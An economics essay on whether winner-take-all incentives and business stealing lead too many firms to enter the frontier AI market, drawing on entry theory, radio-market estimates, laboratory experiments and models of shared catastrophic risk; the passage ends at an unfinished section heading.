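# Are there too many frontier AI developers? Excess entry into winner-take-all markets and catastrophic risk

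## What winner-take-all means and what counts as too many

In a winner-take-all market, a few top performers get most of the reward, even when they are only slightly better than the rest. Professional sport and recorded music are the usual examples. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook popularized the term in their 1995 book, *The Winner-Take-All Society*, which argued that such markets attract more contestants than is good for society. The same worry now applies to the companies that build the most capable AI models. An added concern is that a developer in a hurry might cause a disaster that harms people who never took part in the contest.

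### Reward by rank

In much ordinary work, pay depends on output. *Falling Behind*, Frank's (2007) testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, gives the example of piece-rate factory work, where someone who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns one percent more than a coworker who assembles 100. The extra widget doesn't reduce the coworker's pay. Frank contrasted this with personal income tax software. Once buyers agreed on which program was the most complete and the easiest to use, the lower-ranked programs quickly disappeared. TurboTax may have been only slightly better than its nearest rivals, but its developer earned enormously more. This is a rank-based prize, a reward that depends on performance relative to rivals. If a rival had improved its program a little more, TurboTax could have lost the market without getting any worse.

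The Kirkus review of the 1995 book *The Winner-Take-All Society* lists two features of these markets: rewards depend on relative performance, and they are concentrated on a few people. A narrow lead brings a fortune only when both features are present. A teacher who gives an A to the top half of the class rewards relative performance but spreads the rewards widely. A farmer with ten times as much land as the neighbors may earn ten times as much, but that income depends on how much wheat the farm produces, not on the farmer's rank.

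The standard explanation of how small leads become fortunes comes from the economist Sherwin Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement 2002) sets out its two conditions. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, so that hearing several mediocre singers does not make up for missing one outstanding singer. Second, some technology must let a single seller serve a very large audience, as the phonograph did for Enrico Caruso. Suppose every listener values the best singer's performance at ten cents more than the second-best singer's. In a hall with 500 seats, that difference is worth $50. If a million people can buy a recording that costs almost nothing to copy, the same ten-cent difference is worth $100,000, and the second-best singer may sell hardly any records.

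Clement also describes a later model by the economists Boldrin and Levine in which superstars appear even under perfect competition. As copying gets cheaper, all performers at first gain at the same rate. Further improvements then crowd out the least efficient, and in the end the superstar takes the whole market. So very unequal incomes are not, by themselves, evidence that somebody has blocked competition. Nor do they show that too many people have entered, since the singer's $100,000 pays for something that listeners value.

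Rules also affect how much of the prize reaches the winner. Frank gives the example of baseball, where for decades a "reserve clause" made each player the exclusive property of the team that drafted him. Salaries grew little in real terms, even after national television had raised the value of the best players. They rose sharply only after a player, Andy Messersmith, successfully challenged the clause in 1975.

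### How economists decide that there are too many

The private return to entering a market is what the entrant expects to gain after paying its costs. The social return also includes everyone else's gains and losses. The two differ when entry has an externality, an effect on other people that the entrant neither pays for nor gets paid for. Externalities can be harmful, like smoke from a factory, or beneficial, as when one firm's published research helps another.

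A market has free entry if anyone may enter it and firms keep entering as long as they expect to profit. This can be true even if each entrant must first spend $10 billion on chips and buildings. A licensing requirement would restrict entry, and so would a ban on selling chips to firms in some countries.

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) gives the comparison that most of the later economics uses. In its model, many identical firms each decide whether to pay a fixed set-up cost, and firms keep entering until one more would make a loss. The paper compares that number of firms with the number a planner would choose to maximize total surplus, which is the firms' profits plus whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay. There is excess entry if free entry produces more firms than the planner would choose. Free entry can produce too many firms because an entrant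 counts sales taken from rivals as its own gain, or too few because an entrant may not capture everything its product is worth to customers.

The planner in this comparison can fix the number of firms but cannot tell them what to produce or charge once they enter. This restriction matters for AI because most current proposals concern how fast developers move. A government that could enforce a speed limit might reasonably accept more developers than one that could only issue licenses.

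### Three things "too many" can mean

One complaint about excess entry is that it wastes money. If five firms each spend $1 billion to build nearly the same product, and two firms would have served customers almost as well, then about $3 billion has bought little except chances of coming first. Spending on rank is especially prone to this waste, since only one contestant can be first however much they all spend. *Winner-Take-All Society*, an encyclopedia entry by Frank and Cook, attributes the waste to "costly and mutually offsetting investments". Their later article, *Winner-Take-All Markets* (2013), describes conditions under which markets organized like tournaments attract a wastefully large share of inputs.

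Another complaint is that a contest with a few huge prizes may attract people who would have done more good elsewhere. Penguin Random House's summary of the 1995 book gives teaching and engineering as professions left short of talent. This loss partly overlaps with wasted money, because a firm's wage bill already covers what its staff could have earned in their next-best jobs. If those jobs pay about what they are worth to society, the wage bill captures the whole loss. But if a teacher's work is worth much more to society than the salary, a firm that hires the teacher away causes a further loss that doesn't appear in anyone's accounts.

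Finally, an additional firm may raise the chance of a catastrophe, which here means an AI disaster, such as loss of control over a system, whose harm reaches far beyond the developer that caused it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories that compete for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all of them stand to gain. Each laboratory gets the full benefit of reaching the prize sooner but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds, which is a third if there are three equal laboratories. Gan calls the part it ignores the hazard externality, where the hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The laboratories also ignore all losses outside the industry.

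The number of developers could affect this danger in two ways. In Gan's main case, extra developers do harm by making the others race harder, but if all developers move at the same given speed, the total danger is the same however many there are. A speed limit that bound everyone would then make the number of developers nearly irrelevant to catastrophe. Alternatively, each developer might add its own chance of a fatal mistake, so more developers would mean more danger even at a fixed speed. Which of these is closer to the truth affects almost every conclusion about policy.

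### Too many by one count, too few by another

Whether American radio had too many stations depends on whose benefits are counted. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (1999) used data on advertising prices, numbers of stations and listening in 135 metropolitan areas to estimate how much listening and revenue change when a station joins a market. It inferred the stations' fixed costs by assuming free entry. Counting only the benefits to stations and advertisers, there were far too many stations, and free entry wasted the equivalent of 40 percent of the industry's revenue compared with the best number. But station revenue doesn't include the value of programming to listeners, who get radio for free. Advertisers paid about 4.5 cents for an hour of one person's listening. If additional programming was worth a little over three times that to listeners, or somewhere above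 13.5 cents an hour, the actual number of stations was about right.

Danger can reverse the answer. Suppose a medicine can be made only by handling a dangerous virus. Each maker adds one chance in a thousand per year of an accident that would cost outsiders $10 billion, an expected loss of $10 million a year. These figures and those in the table below are invented. The table is in millions of dollars a year, and each row shows the effect of adding that maker to the ones already there.

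| Maker added | Its own profit | Net effect on customers and existing makers | Total before accidents | Expected accident loss | Total for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +30 | +20 | +50 | −10 | +40 |
| Second | +5 | +3 | +8 | −10 | −2 |
| Third | −1 | +4 | +3 | −10 | −7 |

Two makers enter under free entry, because a third would lose money. A planner who ignored accidents would want the third maker anyway, since customers would gain more than the makers lost. A planner who counted accidents would want only one. The industry therefore has one maker too few if accidents are ignored and one too many if they are counted. An argument that AI needs more competition and an argument that it has too many competitors may both be correct in the same way, because one leaves out the danger and the other includes it.

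### Frontier developers, and why their number is in question

A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) instead defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used to adjust the model later. It calls a developer "large" if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Its threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, which is far below the disasters in Gan's model.

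Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less computation than the 10^26 line, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that this is a problem for any scheme that finds dangerous developers by monitoring computation. A commenter replied that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest probably do exceed the line, and under the California law one such model is enough. Still, a developer could plausibly reach the frontier without crossing the line. The law partly addresses this by requiring a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions.

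The number of developers became a pressing question because people inside the industry said in 2026 that competition was preventing them from slowing down. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. They wrote that no company could do it alone because of "intense competitive pressure." In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), warning that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make the risks more acute. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of the same problem, reports that the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected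 that America could not pause because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

These are complaints about speed, and having fewer developers would not necessarily resolve them. Anthropic was founded on the bet that adding a developer could reduce risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company can do this by publishing safety methods that others adopt and by attracting staff who care about safety. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Amodei has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but he is right to compare the world with the extra developer to the world without it, allowing for what its rivals, staff and investors would otherwise have done.

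Making that comparison for the whole industry starts with the prize, because its size determines how many contestants expect entry to pay. Business stealing, the fall in existing firms' sales when another firm enters, comes next, followed by the value of the research that one more team adds, which may make up for it. Those three are needed to judge from the facts of the AI market (who competes, at what cost, for which customers) whether money is being wasted. Talent needs its own estimate, for the reason the teacher's salary illustrates. The risk of catastrophe follows, and it could outweigh everything before it, as it does for the makers of the imaginary medicine. Remedies come last because a cap on the number of developers and a limit on their speed treat different problems.

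## Estimate how many contestants a rank-based prize attracts

Someone deciding whether to become an actor can compare the wage in another job with what acting pays on average, counting the many who fail. Society usually gains much less than that average from one more actor, because audiences benefit only if the newcomer turns out better than everyone already trying, and then only by the difference. Frank and Cook's argument for excess entry is based on this gap between average pay and the gain to society.

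Frank explained why a large prize attracts too many contestants in an essay for The American Prospect, written before the 1995 book appeared. Ideally, people would keep entering only until the expected improvement in the winner's performance just made up for what the last entrant could have earned elsewhere. That improvement shrinks quickly as the field grows. The fastest runner in a school of 1,001 students, Frank wrote, is on average barely faster than the fastest in a school of 1,000. But the extra student has about the same chance of being the fastest as any other, so a large prize keeps attracting people long after they have stopped improving the result. Each entrant ignores that entering makes everyone else less likely to win, which Frank compared to pollution.

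The argument applies even when markets work well. In their 2013 article, Frank and Cook assume free entry and low transaction costs. Frank's essay was partly a reply to Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, who had argued that high salaries were drawing able people away from teaching and public service. Bok blamed those salaries on weak competition. Frank agreed about the drain on talent but thought pay at the top had risen because top performers had become more valuable and employers were competing harder for them. If Bok was right, more competition should help, but on Frank's account it could make the overcrowding worse.

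### Nineteen contestants where four would do

An invented example illustrates how large the excess could be. Anyone may enter a contest by giving up a job that pays 5. Each entrant's quality is a random number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and nobody knows their own quality before entering. The best entrant receives a prize equal to its quality, which is also its work's value to society. The others get nothing, and their work is worth nothing to society.

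With N entrants, the draws divide the range from 0 to 100 into N+1 gaps of the same average size, so the best draw averages 100N/(N+1). Each entrant has one chance in N of being the best, so entering is worth 100/(N+1) on average. People enter as long as entering is worth at least 5, so 19 enter. The Nth entrant raises the expected best draw by only 100/(N(N+1)), which falls below 5 after the fourth entrant.

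| Entrants | Expected best | Expected payoff to each entrant | Added to the expected best by the last entrant | Surplus after forgone wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 8.3 | 60.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 16.7 | 3.3 | 58.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 40.9 |
| 19 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The surplus is highest, at 60, with 4 entrants (or 3, since the fourth adds exactly what it gives up in wages). With 19 entrants it is zero, because they have given up 95 in wages to produce a winner worth 95. Economists call this rent dissipation, the spending of a prize's value on the effort to win it. None of the 19 has made a mistake, since each gets 5 on average, the same as in the job they left.

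In this example, the Nth entrant's expected payoff is always N times the value that entrant adds. The nineteenth expects to receive 5, of which about 0.26 is new value and 4.74 comes out of the expected winnings of the other eighteen.

### What changes the answer

The ratio of 19 to 4 depends heavily on the winner keeping the full value of their work. If the winner kept half and customers got the rest, 9 people would enter. If the winner kept a quarter, 4 would enter, which is the best number, and with a tenth only 1 would enter, which is too few. A tax on the prize would discourage entry in the same way, and Frank and Cook proposed steeper taxes on top incomes partly for this reason.

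A prize can also be worth more to the winner than to society. Frank mentions a lawyer who improves a client's chance of winning a $1 billion lawsuit by 1 percent. The client would sensibly pay several million dollars for this, but on average the other side loses the $10 million that the client gains. If the prize in the example were twice the winner's quality, 39 people would enter, and society would be 97.5 worse off than if nobody had.

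Excess entry also depends on how good the runner-up is and whether customers can still turn to it. If they can, the winner can charge only for the margin by which it is better. With N entrants that margin averages 100/(N+1), and each entrant has one chance in N of collecting it, so entering is worth 100/(N(N+1)). The last entrant adds exactly that amount to the expected best, so free entry stops at 4 and there is no excess. The singer whose listeners paid ten cents more to hear the best performer earned a prize of this kind. A software company whose customers can't easily switch, or whose rivals have closed down, can charge for more than its margin, which leads to excess entry again.

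Unequal ability can also prevent overcrowding, as long as candidates know how they compare. Suppose only three candidates draw their quality from the range 0 to 100, and everyone else draws from 0 to 50. Once the three strong candidates have entered, a weaker one can expect only 1.25 from entering, so they stay in the job that pays 5. Three people enter, and the surplus is 60. Now suppose sixteen of the weaker candidates wrongly believe they are as good as the strong ones. All nineteen enter, which raises the expected best quality from 75 to 76.25 but gives up another 80 in wages, turning the surplus of 60 into a loss of 18.75.

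The example also assumes that the losers' work is worthless, which is often untrue of research. Suppose instead that every entrant, win or lose, produces something worth 4 to other people, who get it for free. The best number of entrants rises from 4 to 9. Nineteen still enter, but the surplus is now 76, close to the maximum of 81. So fairly modest benefits from losers' work can remove most of the waste even when far too many contestants enter. If the work were worth 5 or more, no number of entrants would be too many.

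### The critics' replies

*Losing Argument*, the columnist James Glassman's review of Frank and Cook's 1995 book in Reason, complained that the book offered anecdotes about film stars and athletes but no real measurements. Glassman suggested that film stars and athletes might be earning more only because studios and team owners could no longer hold their pay down, and chief executives because their companies had grown. The only evidence of wasted talent he could find in the book was that people overestimate their chances in lotteries and other gambling, and he thought they take careers more seriously. He guessed that little talent is wasted, since a singer who isn't going to be a great soprano soon finds out.

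Glassman was right that the argument needs numbers, though his own estimate was also a guess. The argument explains why a contest might attract too many people, but to estimate the size of the excess, one would have to measure how much of the value the winner keeps and how much the losers' work is worth.

Some of his other replies are weaker. He pointed out that a more crowded contest produces a better winner, but in the example, going from 4 entrants to 19 raises the expected value of the best entrant by 15 and costs 75 in wages. He also argued that runners-up often do well, since an executive who fails to become chief executive still has a good salary. But that also makes entering more attractive. Suppose contestants earn 4 for useful work while they compete, so that trying costs them only 1. The best number of entrants is then 9, but 99 enter, and their combined costs again use up the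 whole value of the prize. The same happens if trying costs 1 because losers find out quickly and leave.

It matters a lot whether people learn how good they are before or after they pay to enter. A singer can learn a good deal from a few auditions, but a company that has to train a large AI model to find out whether it can train a good one learns much of this after spending the money.

Glassman's best point may be that large prizes make people work harder, including those who lose. This effect is missing from the example, where quality doesn't depend on effort.

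Other critics doubted that winner-take-all markets would keep spreading. On the "long tail" view, online shops make it easier to sell unpopular products, so these should take sales from the hits. In a 2014 op-ed, part of which NYU Stern republished, Frank replied that the opposite had happened in entertainment, citing the Harvard Business School professor Anita Elberse. This gives some support to his view of music and films, but it doesn't show how concentrated any other industry will become.

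### Laboratory tests of entry

The theory is hard to test on actual careers, because nobody knows what each contestant expected or could have earned elsewhere. In a laboratory, the experimenter can set all of this. *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market* (Fischbacher and Thöni, 2007) reports the first experiment on entry into such a market, with 129 undergraduates in Zurich. In each of ten rounds, students in groups of 7 or 11 decided simultaneously whether to enter. Those who stayed out received 40 or 50 points with equal probability, or 45 on average. One randomly chosen entrant won a prize, and the other entrants got nothing. The prize grew with the number of entrants, to reflect the tendency of larger contests to produce better winners. It was 100 points for one entrant, 130 for two, 155 for three and 175 for four.

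The best number of entrants for the group as a whole was one. A second would add 30 points to the prize and give up 45. But a second or third entrant could still expect to profit, since a one-in-three chance of 155 is worth 51.7. A fourth could expect only 43.8. In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain by changing only their own decision, between 3 and 3.8 students would enter on average, whatever the size of the group. (The average can be a fraction because students may decide at random.)

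In fact, an average of 4.11 contestants entered in groups of 7 and 5.32 in groups of 11. For a group of 7, having four entrants instead of one reduced the total payoff from 370 points to 310. The figure for groups of 11 is less certain because it comes from only three sessions, which averaged 4.25, 5.10 and 6.60 entrants, but all three averages were higher than that of any session with groups of 7. This fits Frank and Cook's conjecture that excess entry gets worse as the number of potential entrants grows, although the equilibrium did not predict it here.

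The students don't seem to have underestimated the competition. In groups of 7, they guessed on average that 3.49 others would enter, and 3.52 did. A liking for risk doesn't seem to explain their behavior either. Only 25 to 30 percent said they would pay more for a hypothetical lottery ticket than its expected value, too few to account for the excess entry, and these students didn't enter more often than the rest. Fischbacher and Thöni speculated that some people enjoy competing or imagine they can influence a random draw.

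*Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) tested these ideas with 154 students in St. Gallen. Each group of 14 played 20 rounds in which one entrant won everything and 20 in which the entrants split the same total equally. For any given number of entrants, the average payoff from entering was the same in both versions, so people who dislike risk should have entered less often when one winner took everything, but the students entered more often.

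| Experiment | Group size | How entrants were paid | Best number for the group | Equilibrium | Average number who entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and Thöni | 7 | One winner | 1 | 3 to 3.8 | 4.11 |
| Fischbacher and Thöni | 11 | One winner | 1 | 3 to 3.8 | 5.32 |
| Laferrière and colleagues | 14 | Equal shares | 1 | 3 to 3.8 | 4.39 |
| Laferrière and colleagues | 14 | One winner | 1 | 3 to 3.8 | 6.08 |

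When entrants shared the money, their number gradually fell, and by the last two rounds it was no longer clearly different from the prediction. With a single winner, excess entry persisted to the end. The shared-prize result agrees with earlier experiments using shared markets, where entry usually settled close to the equilibrium.

Laferrière and colleagues tested whether students believed they could influence a lottery draw. Each student picked a symbol and said how much they would pay to keep it. Every symbol had the same chance, so a student who didn't believe they could influence the draw should have offered nothing. More than half offered little or nothing, and those who offered more did not enter the market noticeably more often.

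To test whether students entered for the joy of winning, the experimenters removed the rivals. Another 53 students faced the same gamble, but their chances depended on what earlier groups had done, so they weren't competing with anyone in the room. They chose the gamble 47.5 percent of the time, against 45.8 percent for students in the original contest. When the experimenters also told students the exact odds, the figures were 42.5 and 40.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. If students had been entering for the pleasure of beating other people, fewer should have chosen the gamble when they had no rivals.

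Probability weighting, the tendency to treat a small chance as larger than it is, was the explanation that fitted best. With six entrants, each has a one in six chance of winning 200 points. That is worth 33.3 points on average, less than the 45 from staying out. But someone who treats one in six as 23 percent will value the chance at 46 points and enter. In a further experiment, Laferrière and colleagues estimated how individual students weighed probabilities, and those who distorted them in this way accounted for most of the excess entry. Such people would enter too often even if they knew the odds and didn't overestimate their own ability.

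### Is overconfidence to blame?

Chance alone picked the winner in these experiments, so participants could not be overconfident about their skill. *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Camerer and Lovallo, 1999) had earlier included skill. Each participant started a round with $10 and could keep it by staying out of the market. The market had room for 2, 4, 6 or 8 successful entrants, who shared $50 according to rank, and every other entrant lost the $10. Entrants as a group therefore lost money when more than five of them ranked too low to share the prize. Ranks were random in half of the rounds, and in the other half they depended on how well participants solved puzzles or answered a quiz about sports and current events.

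More people entered when ranks depended on skill. Participants also forecast the number of entrants, and these forecasts indicated that the main cause was overconfidence in their own ability, not underestimating the number of rivals. Entry was highest in sessions where the invitation had said pay would depend on skill. Volunteers for those sessions apparently forgot that the others had volunteered for the same reason.

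That finding has not held up well. Six of the eight original sessions included only men. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that betting on skill increased entry. Telling people in advance that skill would matter reduced entry, mainly because the women who then volunteered did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more often. A second experiment replaced the quiz with an addition task and found no effect of overconfidence on entry.

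The type of task also seems to matter. Laferrière and colleagues cite several experiments in which skill-based competitions attracted too many entrants when the task was easy but not when it was difficult. Building a leading AI model is difficult, so this is a reason to doubt that overconfidence has attracted too many developers. They also cite a study of entrepreneurs by Wu and Knott, which found excess entry where founders were very uncertain of their own ability but could predict demand fairly well. New AI developers probably fit the first condition better than the second. Overconfidence is a possible cause of excess entry into AI, but the experiments don't give much reason to assume it, and the nineteen contestants in the example would enter without it.

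### What students can tell us about funded firms

These experiments test whether people stop entering once entry no longer pays on average. With a single winner, many students kept entering, even after 20 rounds of practice. The experiments can't show how many AI developers would be best, because Fischbacher and Thöni chose payoffs that made one entrant best for the group, and other payoffs would have given a different number.

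It is unclear whether companies would do the same. The students were deciding how to earn about $35 in an afternoon, and nobody had to approve their choices. The founder of an AI company may need to persuade investors to put in billions, and some of those investors will have calculated the odds. Investors can also spread their money over many companies, which makes it reasonable to back one that will probably fail. Relying on investors should therefore weaken the effect of probability weighting, but won't remove it if they are also drawn to long odds. It also doesn't solve the basic problem in the example, where entrants who judge their chances perfectly still enter until there is no surplus left.

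Frontier AI also has far fewer potential entrants than acting, since almost anyone can try to become an actor but an organization must raise a lot of money to train a leading AI model. Excess entry in the laboratory was worse in larger groups, so the results are mildly reassuring about AI in this respect, at least as long as entry stays expensive.

A high failure rate doesn't by itself show that too many companies entered a market, because many would fail even if the number of entrants were right. In the example, three out of four contestants lose at the best number, and eighteen out of nineteen lose under free entry. Failure is also common among actual companies. Laferrière and colleagues cite a study of American manufacturing in which 61.5 percent of new plants had closed within five years and 79.6 percent within ten. If most of today's AI developers eventually fail, that alone won't show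 that there were too many of them.

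## Check how much of a new firm's business is taken from rivals

Most firms don't compete in contests like those described so far, where everyone but the winner gets nothing. Several restaurants can sell dinners on the same street for years, and when another opens, each existing one loses a few customers to it. This is called business stealing, and it can lead to too many firms even without a prize for coming first.

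Suppose the new restaurant serves 100 dinners a night and earns $10 on each after paying for the food. Rent and other fixed costs come to $900 a night, so the owner makes $100. But 80 of the diners would otherwise have eaten at other restaurants on the street, which also earn $10 a dinner and so lose $800 between them. Together, the restaurants are $700 a night worse off. Society gains from the opening only if the diners' enjoyment of the new place is worth over $700 more than they pay there.

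### The theorem and its proof

Mankiw and Whinston's theorem makes this accounting general. Their model has two stages: firms decide whether to pay the set-up cost, and those that enter then compete to sell the same product. It leaves open how they compete, as long as three assumptions hold:

- Total output rises as more firms enter, toward some finite limit.
- Each firm's own output falls as more firms enter, which is business stealing.
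- The price is never below the cost of producing one more unit.

Now add one firm to a market that already has N. (Strictly, the proof adds a tiny fraction of a firm, so that calculus applies.) Customers value the newcomer's output at the market price, P, so what it contributes after production and set-up costs is exactly its profit. Meanwhile the existing firms cut back. Each unit they stop making was worth P to customers and would have cost c to produce, so society loses P − c on it. The price also drops a little, but customers save exactly what the firms lose on those sales, so this cancels out. The result is:

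value to society of one more firm = its profit − (P − c) × output that existing firms give up

In symbols, dW/dN = π + N(P − c)(dq/dN). Here W is total surplus, π is each firm's profit, and dq/dN, which is negative, is the change in each firm's output q as another firm enters.

At the best number of firms, one more would add nothing to welfare, so dW/dN is zero. If the price is above c, each firm must still be making a profit at that point, equal to the value of the output that one more entrant would displace. That profit attracts more firms. As they enter, the price and each firm's sales fall, which lowers profit per firm, but it reaches zero only after the market has passed the best number.

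Mankiw and Whinston assume that the planner cannot control prices. They justify this by noting that the law allows firms to avoid a price war as long as each decides independently. A government can also refuse a license more easily than it can learn a firm's costs and set its prices. This restriction affects how many firms the planner should allow, because when firms charge too much, letting in another firm is one of the planner's few ways to lower prices.

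### Three firms or seven

Mankiw and Whinston's main example uses Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' quantities as given. Suppose the most any customer would pay is 8 above the cost of making a unit, each additional unit sold lowers the price by 1, and entering costs 1. With N firms, each sells 8/(N+1) units at a price 8/(N+1) above unit cost, so each makes a profit of 64/(N+1)² − 1.

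| Firms | Units sold by each | Profit of each | Customers' gain | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 15.00 | 8.00 | 23.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 6.11 | 14.22 | 26.44 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 | 27.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 20.48 | 26.72 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 22.22 | 26.11 |
| 6 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 23.51 | 25.35 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 24.50 | 24.50 |

Surplus is highest, at 27, with three firms, but seven enter and it falls to 24.5. When the fourth firm enters, it makes a profit of 1.56 and customers gain 2.48, but the three existing firms lose a total of 4.32. The fourth firm takes three-quarters of its sales from rivals, and the seventh takes six-sevenths.

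Customers are best off with seven firms. Their gain rises from 18 to 24.5, while the firms' combined profit falls from 9 to zero. So anyone who judges the market only by its prices will always want another firm. A planner who could also order firms to sell at cost would want only one, since one firm could then serve everyone with a single set-up cost. Total surplus would be 31, though the firm would need a subsidy to cover its set-up cost.

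The excess grows in larger markets. Thirteen firms enter where five would be best, and twenty-six enter where eight would be best. But the loss is much smaller than these numbers suggest. In the example, going from three firms to seven adds 4 in set-up costs, but the additional firms push prices down, and the extra sales recover 1.5 of that, leaving a loss of 2.5. Mankiw and Whinston measured the loss against the potential surplus, which is everything customers could gain if the product sold at cost and nobody had to pay to enter. The potential surplus in the example is 32, so the loss is 7.8 percent. It is about 5 percent in the market with thirteen firms and 3.8 percent in the one with twenty-six.

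### How much depends on prices

Much more is lost if the additional firms don't compete on price. Suppose the firms in the example act as a cartel and always sell 4 units in total, as a monopolist would. One firm could supply all 4 units, and total surplus would be 23. But the cartel earns 16 above the cost of production, so sixteen firms enter, each paying 1 to enter and taking an equal share. Total surplus falls to 8. This is again rent dissipation, although the firms aren't competing for first place.

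At the other extreme, firms may be price-takers, which treat the market price as given and produce until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. Society then loses nothing when a rival makes one unit fewer, and free entry brings in the right number of firms. Wheat farming comes closer to this than most industries.

Low set-up costs also make excess entry less serious. If entering the Cournot market cost 0.01 instead of 1, 79 firms would enter when 18 would be best, but the loss would be only about 1.6 percent of the potential surplus. Mankiw and Whinston proved that the loss disappears as the set-up cost approaches zero, as long as firms come to behave like price-takers as their number grows. Firms in the cartel do not, and the loss there approaches half of the potential surplus. In any case, the result is not very reassuring for an industry that costs billions to enter.

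### When too few firms enter

The proof allowed the number of firms to be a fraction. With whole firms, free entry can produce too few, but under the three assumptions it falls short by at most one. That one firm can still make a large difference to total surplus. Suppose a single firm would charge the monopoly price, but two would compete until they were selling at cost. A second firm would never recover its set-up cost, so it stays out. Using the same numbers as before, total surplus is 23 with one firm and would be 30 with two. The loss of 7 is nearly three times the loss from four unnecessary firms under Cournot competition.

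A new firm can also increase its rivals' sales. For example, a second antique shop may attract enough visitors to the street to increase the first shop's sales. In that case entry is worth more to society than to the entrant, and too few firms enter.

*Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) extended these results to more industries. Mankiw and Whinston had assumed that the cost of one more unit never falls as a firm produces more, which rules out many firms whose cost per unit falls as they grow. Amir and colleagues proved that under Cournot competition, business stealing still leads to too many firms when there are limited savings of this kind, although in one of their examples free entry produces the best number. When entry expands rivals' sales, there are always too few firms. They also compared free entry with a planner who controls both production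 and entry, and found that free entry leads to too many firms whether or not entrants steal business.

The most important exception is when the newcomer's product differs from the others. Economists use the term "variety effect" for the part of a new product's benefit to customers that its seller doesn't capture as profit. In the restaurant example, the 100 diners would have to gain an average of $7 each from having another menu to offset the loss. If they gained $10 each, the new restaurant would leave society $300 a night better off.

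Theory can't settle whether the variety effect outweighs business stealing, so someone has to measure both in the market concerned. Michael Spence showed in 1976 that the variety effect always outweighs business stealing in one standard model of varied products, so too few firms enter. In that model, a firm collects only a fixed fraction of the value its product adds for customers, such as $80 of every $100. Roger Koenker and Martin Perry later kept Spence's assumptions about customers but changed how firms respond to each other, and found cases where too many firms enter. Mankiw and Whinston found other customer preferences for which business stealing always outweighs the variety effect.

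The theorem also applies only to firms that sell alongside each other, so a race for a single discovery, where the loser may have nothing to sell, needs a different model.

### Measuring the excess in radio

Researchers can measure business stealing by comparing markets with different numbers of firms. American radio suits this method because each city is roughly a separate market. If people in cities with more stations listen to much more radio, the additional stations are finding new audiences. If they hardly listen more, the stations are mostly taking listeners from each other. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, by Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel, uses a single number to measure where cities fall between these cases. The journal version raised the estimated waste from 40 percent of the industry's revenue to 45 percent. Both estimates leave out what the programs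 were worth to listeners.

The 1999 model treated all stations as equally different from one another, so a city's fourth rock station added as much variety as its first. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel corrected this in *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets* (2015), using 2001 data that sorted stations by format. They could not observe a station's running cost, so they worked out limits on it from the number of stations in each format. If a city has three rock stations, all three must be covering their costs, and a fourth would presumably lose money. The cost of running one therefore lies between what a station earns when there are three and what it would earn if there were four.

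When Berry and colleagues applied the old model to the new data, they found about four times as many stations as would be best for stations and advertisers. With their new model, which allows for differences between stations, they found about twice as many. A planner concerned only with those two groups would close 50 to 60 percent of the stations in most formats. The 1999 study had left open whether there were still too many stations once listeners' enjoyment was counted. Berry and colleagues tried several ways of putting a money value on that enjoyment and concluded that there probably were.

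These estimates assume free entry, but American stations need a federal license. If a fourth rock station stayed out because it couldn't get a license, rather than because it would have lost money, running a station may cost less than the model implies. In that case, the excess stations waste less than estimated.

Having more firms also doesn't necessarily give customers more variety. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* (1999) followed 243 American radio markets through a wave of mergers between 1993 and 1997. In major markets, an index of ownership concentration rose by almost 65 percent on average. Concentration reduced the number of stations entering but increased the variety of programs. One explanation that fits the data is that owners positioned their stations to leave no gap for a newcomer. The published version, Berry and Waldfogel (2001), lacked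 the data to study how the mergers affected advertising prices, so it can't show whether they were good overall.

### Estate agents and the fixed commission

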